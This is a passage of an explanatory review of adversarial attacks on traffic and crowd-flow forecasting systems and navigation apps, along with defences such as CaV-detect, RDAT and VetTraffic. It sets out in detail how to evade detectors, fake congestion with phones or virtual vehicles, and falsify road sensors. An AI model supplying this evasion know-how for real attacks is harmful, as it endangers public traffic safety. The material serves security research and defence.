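No inflow or outflow exceeds the number beside it, so the data are valid. Now a digital attacker raises the inflow of B from 3 to 8 and lowers the outflows of A, C and D by one each. Eight devices have apparently entered B, but only three have left the other cells, so five arrivals have no origin.

CaV-detect is more lenient than the definition, at least as the preprint states its formula. It subtracts each limit from the corresponding flow, adds the two differences, and flags the cell only if the sum is positive. For B, the inflow is 8 − 3 = 5 over its limit and the outflow is 2 − 5 = −3, or 3 under. The sum is 2, so the detector flags the input. If the attacker had raised the inflow only to 6, the sum would have been 3 − 3 = 0, and the detector would have accepted the input even though three arrivals still had no origin. Testing the two limits separately would close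 this gap.

Even the full definition allows large perturbations in a busy district. If 24 neighbouring cells each record 300 departures, they can account for 7,200 arrivals in the central cell, so an attacker could add hundreds of arrivals there without adding any departures. The limits matter most in quiet areas, where few devices leave the neighbouring cells. A stricter detector could also compare total inflow with total outflow, which should be equal apart from traffic across the edge of the grid. In the attack on B, total inflow is 13 and total outflow is only 5.

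### How the CVPR attack works

The authors' own attack is called CVPR, for "consistent, valid and physically-realizable". It makes the perturbation consistent by adding the same pattern to every half-hour in the input. To make it valid, the attack chooses only the added inflows freely and derives the added outflows from them:

$$\delta_{\text{out}}(q) = \sum_{p \in A(q)} w_{pq}\, \delta_{\text{in}}(p), \qquad \sum_{q \in A(p)} w_{pq} = 1$$

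The weight $w_{pq}$ is the share of the devices added to cell $p$ that come from its neighbour $q$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with no added inflow, and let all 24 neighbours of a cell supply equal shares.
2. Work out how many departures each cell must supply to its neighbours.
3. Add the resulting pattern to all the half-hours in the input, run the model, and measure the squared distance between the forecast and the target.
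4. Change the added inflows and the shares by a small step in the direction that reduces this distance.
5. Bring any inflow change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. For a physical attack, which can only add devices, also replace negative changes with zero.
6. Repeat from step 2, usually 500 times.

In the four-cell city, suppose the attacker adds six arrivals to B, taking half of them from A, a third from C and a sixth from D. The outflows of A, C and D rise by 3, 2 and 1, to 6, 4 and 2. B's inflow is now 9, and the other cells' combined outflow is 12. The data remain valid because each added arrival comes with an added departure, so both sides of the inequality rise by the same amount. This argument requires the changes to be non-negative. In the digital version, reducing one cell's inflow can cancel departures that another cell's arrivals depend on.

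The attacker has little control over where the added devices come from. With a budget of 0.1 and 500 steps, each step changes an inflow by one device. The same step size applies to the numbers that determine each neighbour's share of the added devices, so after 500 steps no neighbour can supply more than about 2.7 times as many as another. Every cell that gains devices therefore draws them from all 24 cells around it.

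These constraints reduce what an attacker can do. Suppose a crowd-flow predictor has the same weights as the invented traffic forecaster. It forecasts the inflow of a cell from the current inflow ($x_1$), the current outflow of a neighbouring cell ($x_2$) and the inflow half an hour ago ($x_3$):

$$f(x) = 0.7x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.2x_3$$

If each count may change by 10, the attacker can shift the forecast by these amounts:

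| Constraint | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each count changes independently | 14 | 14 |
| The change is the same every half-hour | 10 | 10 |
| The change is constant and can only add devices | 10 | 0 |

Keeping the change constant weakens the attack, as it did with road speeds. An attacker who can only add devices can no longer lower this forecast, though in a real network extra devices in one place may well lower the forecast for another. The restriction still matters for public safety, because a forecast that is too low could hide a dangerous crowd, whereas one that is too high causes a false alarm.

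### One perturbation for all days, or one for each input?

The CVPR perturbation is universal across time steps, but the preprint is ambiguous about whether it is also universal across inputs. Ali and colleagues write that the perturbation remains constant for all the data. However, their algorithm takes a single history as input and fits the perturbation to it, without averaging over different days.

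The consistency check supports the first reading. If the algorithm produced a new pattern for each half-hour, successive inputs would contain different versions of the same counts and CaV-detect would flag them, but every CVPR input passed. However, the preprint describes no test in which a perturbation fitted to some days is added to others, which is the usual evidence that a perturbation is universal. It therefore remains open whether one pattern of extra devices would mislead these models across different days of the week and weather conditions.

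### How often the attacks evade the detector

All the experiments are white-box, and the attacker tries to make the predictor forecast a particular flow map. Ali and colleagues compared CVPR with FGSM, PGD and iterative FGSM, which divides the full step into many smaller ones. For each attack they report the false acceptance rate, the share of attacked inputs that the detector passes as clean.

| Attack | False acceptance rate of CaV-detect |
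|---|---|
| Standard attacks that ignore the detector | 0% |
| The same attacks, adapted to evade it | About 80% to 100% in most cases |
| CVPR | Over 99.7% |

The detector rejected at most 0.5% of clean inputs. At a rate of 0.5%, a system that makes 48 forecasts a day would raise a false alarm about once every four days. A live system might raise more, because GPS reports that arrive late can change a stored count and make a clean input inconsistent.

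The consistency check alone produced the 0% in the table by rejecting every input from the standard attacks. The validity check caught only some inputs, more as the budget grew and fewer when the target was the MLP. Ali and colleagues suggest that the MLP behaves almost linearly, which would make the perturbations closer to a multiple of the original data, and a multiple of valid data is also valid.

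Knowing about the detector helped the attacker only when they also changed the form of the perturbation. In one version, the attacker kept a separate change for each half-hour and added a very large penalty for inconsistency and invalidity. This had no considerable effect on the forecasts. The researchers give no figures for this version, but they attribute the result to contradictory gradients. The adapted attacks in the table instead use one shared perturbation, which is consistent from the start, so they need a penalty only for invalidity. These attacks succeeded, except for adapted FGSM. With the largest budget, its false acceptance rate fell to 0% on TGCN and STResnet, probably because its single large step overshoots.

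The 0% rate therefore applies only to attackers who do not account for the detector. An attacker who does account for it can reuse one perturbation and get most inputs past it, even without CVPR's special treatment of outflows.

### How far the forecasts moved

Evading a detector is of little use if the forecast hardly changes. Ali and colleagues measure an attack's success by the adversarial loss, the squared distance between the attacked forecast and the attacker's target, so a lower loss means a more successful attack. In the section that defines the loss, they write that a lower value indicates a more robust model, but most of their discussion of the results follows the formula, so that is the better reading.

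When the attacker ignored the detector, CaV-detect, PGD brought the forecasts closest to the target and CVPR was the weakest attack. STResnet, the most accurate model on clean data, was also the easiest to mislead. When the attacks had to evade CaV-detect, CVPR did clearly better than adapted PGD against TGCN and about as well against STResnet. TGCN was the most resistant of the three models in both settings.

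For STResnet with the largest budget, the loss was about 100 under CVPR and adapted PGD, and up to about 145 under the two kinds of FGSM. These figures are presumably sums over all 2,048 outputs, because the models work with values scaled to between 0 and 1. If so, a loss of 100 corresponds to a typical distance from the target of 0.22 per output, or about 220 devices, and a loss of 145 to about 270 devices. Even the better attacks missed their target by a wide margin. The loss also doesn't directly measure how much the forecast overstates or understates the number of people in a given district, which is what a city would want to know.

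Maps of the forecasts give a rough idea of what the attacker could change. When the target was the highest possible inflow everywhere, CVPR typically produced the highest predicted values, with the greatest effect where the original forecast was low. But the attacked maps remained strongly correlated with the originals, sometimes negatively. The attacker could strengthen, weaken or reverse the city's usual pattern more easily than produce a new one.

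Ali and colleagues tested whether a digital attacker could make the models forecast a chosen map. The attacker could change the inputs freely, faced no detector, and had two artificial maps as targets. The MLP produced nearly the same forecast for both. TGCN and STResnet came closer to the targets but did not reproduce either exactly. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which most half-hours look alike. The results suggest that an attacker would have trouble inventing a crowd in a chosen place without changing the rest of the forecast, but they don't prove it's impossible, because PGD might have missed an input that would have worked.

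### From budgets to devices

The models divide each count by 1,000, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows 100 extra arrivals per cell in every half-hour. If the attacker uses the full budget in all 1,024 cells, the totals are large:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Added arrivals per cell | Added arrivals in the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 30,720 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 51,200 |
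| 0.07 | 70 | 71,680 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 102,400 |

Outflow rises by about as much, since each added arrival in one cell is also a departure from another. For comparison, all the TaxiBJ data comes from just over 34,000 taxis.

One device can produce several counts, however. Ali and colleagues treat one count as roughly one device or person, but Zhang and colleagues define inflow as the number of times any vehicle crosses into a cell. A taxi that crosses the border between two cells six times in half an hour adds three arrivals and three departures to each cell, so about 17,000 such taxis could produce all 102,400 arrivals.

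An attacker who cares about only one district might need far fewer taxis. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, each layer of STResnet combines a cell with its immediate neighbours, and a version with two residual blocks has six such layers. If the simplified model has the same structure, the forecast for a cell depends only on cells up to six steps away, a 13 by 13 square of 169 cells. Filling these to the limit takes 16,900 arrivals per half-hour, or about 2,800 taxis that each cross six cell borders, which is still a large fleet. The experiments do not test this case, because their targets are maps of the entire city.

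Ali and colleagues simulated attackers with 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 devices. Spread evenly, 15,000 devices would add fewer than 15 arrivals to each cell. At 100 devices per cell, 15,000 would cover 150 cells and 500 would cover only five. The simulated attacker could read the model's weights and inputs but could not alter the data, and could query the model at most 20 times. The query limit is hard to justify, because an attacker who has the weights could run a copy of the model and query it any number of times. A real attacker with the same knowledge could therefore prepare a better perturbation than the ones tested.

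With the smaller fleets, which an attacker is most likely to have, PGD did better than CVPR on all three models. PGD's perturbations were less valid, and CVPR, which was designed to be realistic, has to satisfy additional constraints that limit it more when the budget is tight.

The comparison between physical and digital attacks is less clear. Ali and colleagues report notably smaller losses in the device test than in the digital test, and conclude that physical attackers find it harder to reach their target. But by their own formula, smaller losses would mean that the forecasts ended up closer to the target. Either they have reversed the metric here or the two tests are not comparable for some other reason. The argument that physical attacks are harder has to be based on the number of devices and how they would have to move.

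### Devices that pile up

Inflow and outflow measure movement, so a phone left in a parked car adds nothing to either. To keep up a constant perturbation, the attacker has to keep devices crossing borders. Ali and colleagues do not work out where these devices end up, but the arithmetic is simple. If a perturbation adds $\delta_{\text{in}}(p)$ arrivals and $\delta_{\text{out}}(p)$ departures to a cell in every half-hour, then after $T$ half-hours the number of extra devices in the cell is

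$$T \times \big(\delta_{\text{in}}(p) - \delta_{\text{out}}(p)\big)$$

Suppose an attacker adds 96 arrivals to one cell every half-hour by taking four devices from each of its 24 neighbours. The pattern is valid and within the limit of 100 per cell. After three hours, 576 extra devices have collected in the middle cell. After a day there are 4,608, and each neighbour has supplied 192. The perturbation in the data stays the same, but the attacker must move another 96 devices each half-hour to maintain it.

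The attacker could reuse the same fleet indefinitely by sending all 96 devices back within the same half-hour. But the return trips add 96 departures to the middle cell and four arrivals to each neighbour, so the model no longer receives the perturbation that the attacker computed. The changed perturbation could have a weaker effect on the forecast, or even the opposite of the intended one.

Vehicles from the outer ring, which contains 16 of the 24 neighbours, also have to drive through the inner ring to reach the middle. At 30 km/h, a vehicle takes about two minutes to cross a cell, long enough to report its position. The inner cell then records an unplanned arrival and departure, but CVPR treats the trip as a direct move.

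A constant perturbation can last indefinitely only if every cell gains as many devices as it loses. Vehicles driving in a loop satisfy this condition. If 100 vehicles are spread evenly over a loop of four cells and each moves to the next cell every half-hour, every cell records 25 extra arrivals and 25 extra departures per half-hour for as long as they keep driving. An attack's calculation could require $\delta_{\text{in}}(p) = \delta_{\text{out}}(p)$ in every cell and allow moves only between adjacent cells. CVPR imposes neither requirement, and Ali and colleagues did not measure how much of its effect would remain if it did.

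### In what sense the attack is realisable

In the preprint's introduction, Ali and colleagues write that a physical attack needs an "impractically large" number of devices, especially if CaV-detect is in use, but in the conclusion they write that universal perturbations make physical realisation possible. The two statements are compatible only if "realisable" has the weaker sense that real devices could in principle produce the numbers, however many devices that takes. In the abstract of the journal version, where the attack is renamed CVP, Ali and colleagues still describe physical simulation as "extremely challenging".

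Flow conservation makes it doubtful that attacks lasting more than a few hours are physically realisable even in the weaker sense, unless the devices circulate. The devices would also have to be of a kind the system counts. TaxiBJ records only taxis, so a van full of phones would not change its counts. It might affect a system that tracks phones, as people have shown by creating false traffic on a live map. Ali and colleagues deployed no phones or vehicles.

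## Has false traffic been produced outside the laboratory?

False traffic has appeared on at least two live navigation services. In Berlin, an artist pulled a cart full of phones along nearly empty streets until Google Maps showed a traffic jam. Researchers in the United States made Waze show false jams with software that imitated phones. Another group attacked traffic lights that rely on reports from approaching cars, but only in simulation.

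Only the cart was a physical attack. Its phones reported their true positions, and Google's software treated them as slow cars. In the other two cases, the attackers made up positions and speeds that no sensor had recorded.

Unlike FGSM and PGD, these attacks did not use gradients. An attacker does not need gradients to mislead a congestion map, since anyone can guess that slow vehicles will make a road look congested.

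### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

In Android Authority's interview *One year, 99 phones* (2020), the artist Simon Weckert traced the idea for his fake traffic jam to a May Day demonstration in Berlin. Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam around him although there were no cars nearby, apparently because the crowd's phones were moving slowly. He later loaded 99 phones running Google Maps into a small red cart and pulled it through the city for a day. The streets he walked along turned red on the map, including one that passes Google's Berlin office.

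Weckert told Vice that he spent an hour or two at each spot. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, the map changed only while the cart was moving, and he often had to pull it up and down the same street first. The map returned to normal when another vehicle using Google Maps drove past.

That last detail suggests that Google did not simply average the speeds of all the phones on a street. Ninety-nine phones at 3 mph and one at 30 mph average less than 4 mph, which would still look like a jam. The software may give more weight to fast phones, because slow ones can belong to pedestrians but nobody can drive through a real jam at 30 mph.

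Google did not dispute that the trick had worked. It said it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but joked that it hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". CNN reported that the company called the trick a rare case. Google would not tell Inverse whether it planned to use what it had learned.

The evidence that the map changed is fairly good. It includes a video, Google's response, and an Android Authority report that other people have repeated the trick with as few as 20 phones. The evidence for any effect on drivers is much weaker. Weckert says the false jams diverted cars, but he described this to Vice as his "subjective feeling". He mostly used small streets outside rush hour, so Android Police (2020) concluded that he probably affected only a handful of drivers. He has also kept the date secret to protect the accounts on the phones, which makes it hard to compare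 the video with other traffic records.

The colour of a street on the map shows current traffic, so the action is not evidence of how a forecasting model would respond. It also affected only one street at a time, whereas the digital attack by Ali and colleagues could change every cell of a city's grid at once.

### Virtual vehicles in Waze

An attacker who doesn't have 99 phones can imitate them in software. In a Sybil attack, one person controls many false identities. On a navigation service, each identity can be a virtual vehicle that reports whatever position and speed the attacker chooses. In *Ghost Riders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this on Waze, which Google bought in 2013. Waze estimates traffic from the positions of its users' phones. The researchers chose remote roads in the early hours and stopped a test if a real Waze user came near.

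| Virtual vehicles | Conditions | What Waze showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 slow | Empty road | A jam, which lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove by |
| 3 slow, 2 fast | Both groups passed every 10 minutes | A jam throughout the 50-minute test |
| 1,000 slow | Rural highway in Texas, at 15 mph | A jam after 5 minutes, which lasted for the rest of the hour |

The single-vehicle result held on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia. One virtual phone could also report a false accident anywhere on the map, and the report stayed there for about half an hour. The false accidents appeared on Google Maps as well, but the false jams did not.

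The test with two fast vehicles is the most relevant to a real attack, because they stood in for ordinary drivers. To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, Wang and colleagues varied the numbers of slow and fast vehicles and fitted a formula to the speeds on the map:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{major}}\, S_{\text{major}} + N_{\text{minor}}\, S_{\text{avg}}}{N_{\text{major}} + N_{\text{minor}}}$$

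Here $N_{\text{major}}$ and $N_{\text{minor}}$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, $S_{\text{major}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the ordinary average speed of all vehicles. The formula shifts the estimate towards the larger group's speed.

On a highway, Waze showed a jam when the estimate fell below 40 mph. Suppose three virtual vehicles report 10 mph and two real drivers report 65 mph. The ordinary average is 32 mph, and the formula gives (3 × 10 + 2 × 32) / 5 = 18.8 mph, so Waze would show a jam. With two slow vehicles and three fast ones, the average is 43 mph and the formula gives 56.2 mph, so it would not. At these speeds the attacker needs a majority, and any majority is enough, because the estimate stays below 24 mph when most vehicles are slow and above 51 mph when most are fast.

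An attacker can outnumber real users much more easily on an empty road than in a city at rush hour. Software makes large numbers of virtual vehicles easy to run, and a single server ran all 1,000 using 2% of its processor. But Wang and colleagues put them all on one highway with no real users for miles around, so the test does not show that an attacker could outnumber real drivers across a city, or escape detection while trying.

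A false jam can also redirect drivers. Waze rerouted a test user when the estimated time through the jam exceeded the estimated time for a detour. The attacker only had to raise a travel-time estimate, which is easier than making a learned forecast take a chosen value.

These tests are much better documented than the Berlin action. The researchers repeated them on different roads, and their formula predicted the results of a further set of runs. They cite another team that had produced false jams with up to 15 imitated phones.

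Wang and colleagues had first written up these results by November 2014, however, and Waze has changed since. By October 2015 the app was sending a phone's location only while the user was driving, and it later added verification by text message, which the researchers bypassed. Most of the changes they describe made it harder to track individual users, a separate problem they had also reported. Sybil attacks remain a research topic, and Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos study them in navigation apps in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (2025).

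### A defence based on physical meetings

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the fact that virtual vehicles can never be physically close to a real phone. Waze would occasionally have one phone broadcast a random code by Wi-Fi, and a phone in a nearby car would send the code back to Waze. In highway trials, the second phone almost always received the signal within 80 metres and rarely did beyond 140 metres.

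Each successful exchange records a meeting between two accounts, and over time the meetings form a network. Real users are linked to many others like them, but virtual vehicles are linked to real users only through whatever real phones the attacker carries.

An algorithm called SybilRank then takes short random walks through the network, starting from a few trusted points such as the Wi-Fi networks of known hotels. Few of these walks cross the links to the virtual vehicles. An account's score depends on how often the walks reach it, adjusted for its number of links, so virtual vehicles tend to score low.

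Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual vehicles. When the attacker used one real phone to meet other users, a randomly chosen virtual vehicle ranked below a randomly chosen real user more than 98% of the time. To lower this to 50%, no better than guessing, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones. Small groups were harder to find, and the figure was 90% for a group of 20. The researchers generated the meetings from a statistical model of how people encounter each other because they had no suitable records of real journeys.

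The defence limits the number of virtual vehicles, but one was enough to produce a jam on an empty road. It would not have stopped Weckert either, because his phones were real and could have passed the test. Wang and colleagues suggested the defence to Waze but do not report that the company adopted it.

### False reports to traffic lights

A false jam on a map delays people only if they change their plans because of it. False data can do more damage when a system acts on them directly. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times the lights at a junction using the position and speed that equipped cars broadcast. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6%.

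The attack requires one car, which can be parked nearby. The car sends messages with a valid digital signature but a false position and speed. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the control algorithm. The attacker tries several false reports on a copy of it and broadcasts the one that would cause the most delay. The attacker repeats this search as traffic changes, so the false report is not a universal perturbation. The attack also targets a planning algorithm rather than a learned forecaster.

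By default, I-SIG plans only two stages ahead, so each direction gets one green light in the plan. The plan has to serve every reported car during that green light. A single false report of a car that is still far away can therefore keep the light green while drivers in other directions wait.

The other weakness is how I-SIG estimates the number of cars that do not broadcast. When fewer than 95% of cars are equipped to broadcast, it extends its estimated queue back to the farthest stopped car that has reported its position, counting one vehicle per 6.56 metres. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres from the junction can therefore produce an estimated queue of about 30 cars, most or all of which do not exist.

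Chen and colleagues tested the attack in a traffic simulator and sent no false messages to real traffic lights. They did use the map of a real junction and an hour of traffic that they had filmed and counted there. Each simulated attack lasted an hour, and they ran each one three times. Total delay rose by these averages:

| Share of cars that broadcast | Planning two stages ahead (default) | Planning five stages ahead |
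|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead almost removes the problem when every car broadcasts, because a late car can wait for a later green light. But planning further ahead makes the attack more damaging when some cars do not broadcast, because the system can postpone the same drivers several times. In one run, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight. About 22% of the drivers who then arrived from that direction needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

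Chen and colleagues also estimate that an attack could make traffic at a junction 23.4% worse than it would be without I-SIG. They combine the 26.6% reduction from the road tests with a 68.1% increase in delay calculated from snapshots of simulated traffic (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). The two figures come from different junctions and methods, so the result is only a rough guide.

Checking signatures does not stop this attack, because the false messages are correctly signed. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the messages with data from sensors the attacker does not control, such as the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, by Shen, Wan and colleagues, takes this approach, combining roadside sensors with rules that real traffic should obey. This comparison works only if the roadside sensors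 are accurate, and an attacker may be able to falsify their readings too.

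## How far can a few falsified road sensors shift a traffic forecast?

Many highway forecasting models take their data from sensors in the road, not from phones or taxis. Zhang's July 2026 study, which also tests the main defences, used recorded data from the San Francisco Bay Area to calculate how false readings would change a forecast. False readings along a five-sensor stretch of freeway and at the sensors next to it made one model forecast 31 mph when traffic was actually moving at 68 mph. All the attacks on forecasts described here are digital, and no one altered a real sensor.

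### How a false reading spreads

Most of the models in these studies, like the forecaster by Li and colleagues, are graph neural networks. Each layer combines a sensor's readings with those of the sensors linked to it, so a model with two such layers bases each forecast on sensors up to two links away. *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (2021) derives this for a common type of graph network and suggests that an attacker could use it by falsifying a few well-chosen sensors and letting the error spread.

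The invented three-input forecaster above behaves the same way. A false drop of 10 mph at the downstream detector lowers its forecast by 5 mph, even though the detector on the forecast road still reports the correct speed. Real forecasters can be much more sensitive. They usually take the last hour of speeds from every sensor, in 12 five-minute steps, and predict the next hour in the same steps.

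### Choosing which sensors to falsify

In *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) falsified the readings of only one sensor. They limited the change to 15 km/h because swings of that size are common in the data. On a network of 200 Californian detectors, attacking the most damaging sensor raised the average error of three forecasters by 15% to 17%, and errors rose by more than 30% at about a tenth of the sensors. Attacking the sensor with the most links raised the average error by only about 5%. The researchers suggest that its many neighbours compensate for its false readings.

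Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, falsified a tenth of the sensors and chose them by gradient:

1. The attacker needs the true future speeds to measure the error, but cannot know them. The model's own forecast, with a little random noise added, takes their place.
2. The attacker computes how strongly each sensor's readings affect the error and selects the tenth with the largest effect.
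3. A version of PGD then changes the readings of those sensors and leaves the others alone.

On PEMS-BAY, the Bay Area dataset of 325 sensors, this attack raised the average error of the Graph WaveNet forecaster from 1.98 to 6.13 mph. On METR-LA, the Los Angeles dataset, the strongest version raised it only from 6.35 to 7.94 mph. The method's choice of sensors made little difference on PEMS-BAY, where the error still reached 5.90 mph with randomly chosen sensors.

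Two of the assumptions are hard to reconcile with the word "practical" in the title. The selected sensors change as traffic changes, but an attacker who has broken into one roadside cabinet cannot move to another every few minutes. The perturbation budget is half the full range of speeds, so on a network with speeds from 0 to 80 mph, each altered reading could be wrong by up to 40 mph. Liu, Liu and Jiang nevertheless say their constraint keeps the changes imperceptible to people.

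### Training on attacked data

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to forecast correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the true future speeds and $L$ for the error. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error.

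Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023) adapted adversarial training to road networks in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, using a method called RDAT. They found that attacking 80% of the sensors at each training step made the model overfit, while attacking 10% gave better protection. RDAT therefore trains a second network to pick a small set of sensors whose falsification would do the most damage. It also keeps the predictions of each version of the forecaster close to those of the previous version, to preserve its resistance to earlier attacks.

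Liu, Zhang and Liu then falsified 20% of the sensors on PEMS-BAY. Without a defence, the average error under the strongest attack was 7.82 mph. RDAT reduced it to 2.09 mph and raised the error on clean data only from 1.78 to 1.80 mph. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 2.20 mph, so most of the benefit came from adversarial training in general.

### A local attack that looks like congestion

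These figures suggest that adversarial training has nearly solved the problem. Zhang argues that they depend on an unrealistic attacker and proposes five changes:

| | Common assumption in earlier work | Zhang's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Has the model | Trains a surrogate on public data |
| Control | Can alter a large share of the sensors | Can alter only a few |
| Observation | Sees every reading | Sees some and estimates the rest |
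| Goal | Raise the average error of the network | Change the forecast for one route |
| Limit | A fixed budget for each reading | Any speed the sensor could report, if it fits the traffic around it |

An attacker who wants to divert traffic from one road has no reason to disturb forecasts for a whole city. The average error across the network can therefore hide the attack. If the error rises by 4 mph at each of five sensors out of 325, the average rises by only 0.06 mph.

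A fixed budget suits photographs better than road sensors, where a false speed stands out mainly when it clashes with nearby or recent readings. Zhang therefore replaces the budget with penalties for such clashes. Writing $z = x+\delta$ for the falsified data, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i \in S_t} \ell\big(f(z)_i,\, y^{\text{jam}}\big) + \lambda_1 \|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}}(z) + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}(z)$$

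and may change only the sensors under the attacker's control. The first term is the distance between the forecasts for the target road, $S_t$, and an invented traffic jam, $y^{\text{jam}}$. The second is the total size of the changes, which keeps them to as few readings as possible. The other two penalise disagreement in space and time:

$$R_{\text{sp}} = \sum_i \big|z_i - \text{average of } i\text{'s neighbours}\big| \qquad R_{\text{tm}} = \sum_{i,t} \big|z_{i,t} - 2z_{i,t-1} + z_{i,t-2}\big|$$

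Suppose every sensor on a long road reads 60 mph, and the attacker lowers one of them to 40. That sensor now differs from the average of its two neighbours by 20, and each neighbour differs from the average of its own neighbours by 10. These differences add up to a spatial penalty of 40. If the attacker also lowers the two neighbours to 50, the penalty falls to 20. Similarly, the time penalty is 40 for a sudden drop from 60 to 40 mph, but 20 if the speed passes through 50. The attacker can therefore lower the forecast with the smallest penalty by faking a gradual slowdown that extends along the road, much like a real traffic jam.

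### Results on five forecasters

Zhang attacked five forecasters on three Californian datasets. PEMS-BAY and METR-LA record speeds, while PeMS-D4 records the number of vehicles every five minutes. Each attack targeted a connected stretch of five sensors. By default, the attacker could also alter every sensor directly linked to that stretch, so more than five sensors were falsified.

On PEMS-BAY, Graph WaveNet's average error on the target stretch was 1.9 mph without an attack. An attack with a fixed budget raised it to 6.1 mph, and the congestion-like attack to 41.1 mph. RDAT, which trains on attacks with a fixed budget, reduced the 41.1 mph error only to 39.7 mph. Zhang's explanation is that a convincing false jam is a valid input, so a model trained to ignore it would also have to ignore real jams.

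Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, RDAT lowered the error in ten and raised it in five. For the STTN forecaster, it cut the error on PEMS-BAY from 40.2 to 20.4 mph.

Zhang's claim that the attack hardly changes the network-wide error also needs qualifying. If the error at five of 325 sensors rises by 39 mph, the network average rises by at least 0.6 mph, provided the other forecasts do not improve. That is an increase of nearly a third from a baseline of about 2 mph. An operator might still miss it, because the later readings used to check the forecast could come from the same falsified sensors.

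Some of the largest errors would not occur in a working system. One model, STAGGCN, had an average error of 105 mph on METR-LA. The error could not exceed 80 mph if forecasts and real speeds were all between 0 and 80 mph, so the model must have produced impossible values, such as negative speeds. Software that rejected such values would limit the error, although the forecast could still show a standstill on an open road.

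These results are also white-box, so they are an upper bound on what the attacker in the table could do. Zhang tested weaker attackers only with the fixed-budget attack. Perturbations computed on a different model still raised the error on the target stretch for every pair of models, but by less. Detailed knowledge of the model did not help much in choosing sensors. In three of four tests, the most damaging choice was the five sensors with the most links, which anyone could find from a map of the network. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun had found the opposite, but they measured damage across the whole network, whereas Zhang measured it at the attacked sensors, where the neighbours have less chance to compensate.

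### The VetTraffic detector

Zhang's own defence, VetTraffic, scores each sensor by how badly its readings fit the traffic around it. It compares the readings with the averages of the sensors upstream and downstream, and measures how abruptly the speed changes. A small neural network turns these measurements into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

In VetTraffic, a second small network uses the score, the neighbours' average and the differences to calculate a correction, which it adds to the forecaster's input. VetTraffic does this rather than replace a suspicious reading with an estimate from neighbouring sensors, because the attacker may have falsified those too. The forecaster has already had adversarial training on the congestion-like attack, and its weights stay fixed while the two small networks learn. The correction starts at zero, so at first the system behaves exactly like the forecaster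 alone.

This selection of results gives the average error on the target stretch:

| Model and dataset | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY (mph) | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA (mph) | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA (mph) | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STTN, METR-LA (mph) | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
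| STTN, PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |

VetTraffic did better than adversarial training on the same attack in 13 of the 15 combinations, tied with it for STGCN on METR-LA, and did slightly worse for STTN on METR-LA. Most of the improvement over an undefended model usually came from the adversarial training, and the detector added less. Neither defence helped Graph WaveNet much on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest network. On PeMS-D4, RDAT protected STTN better than VetTraffic did.

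The attacker in these tests could compute gradients through the detector as well as the forecaster. Zhang also tried an adaptive attack that explicitly lowers the suspicion score. This attack raised Graph WaveNet's error on PEMS-BAY from 11.9 to 13.6 mph, still below the 14.2 mph error with adversarial training alone in that comparison.

Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 80 raised the error from 5.1 to 23.8 mph. Zhang cites this steady rise as evidence that the defence does not merely hide the gradient from the attacker. The standard attack takes 40 steps, so its results understate the error an attacker could cause by running more steps.

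Falsifying a larger area also weakened the defence. When the attacker could alter sensors up to three links from the target instead of one, STGCN's error on PEMS-BAY rose from 12.6 to 32.8 mph with VetTraffic and from 13.7 to 34.8 mph without it. A detector that compares sensors with their neighbours has fewer accurate readings to compare against when most of the neighbours are falsified.

False alarms seem to be rare, at least in ordinary rush-hour traffic. Zhang ran the detector on the slowest quarter of the clean data and it flagged none of it, compared with 62% to 100% of the attacks. But a crash can stop traffic much more suddenly, and Zhang acknowledges that the detector might mistake an unusual real event for an attack.

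### One stretch of freeway

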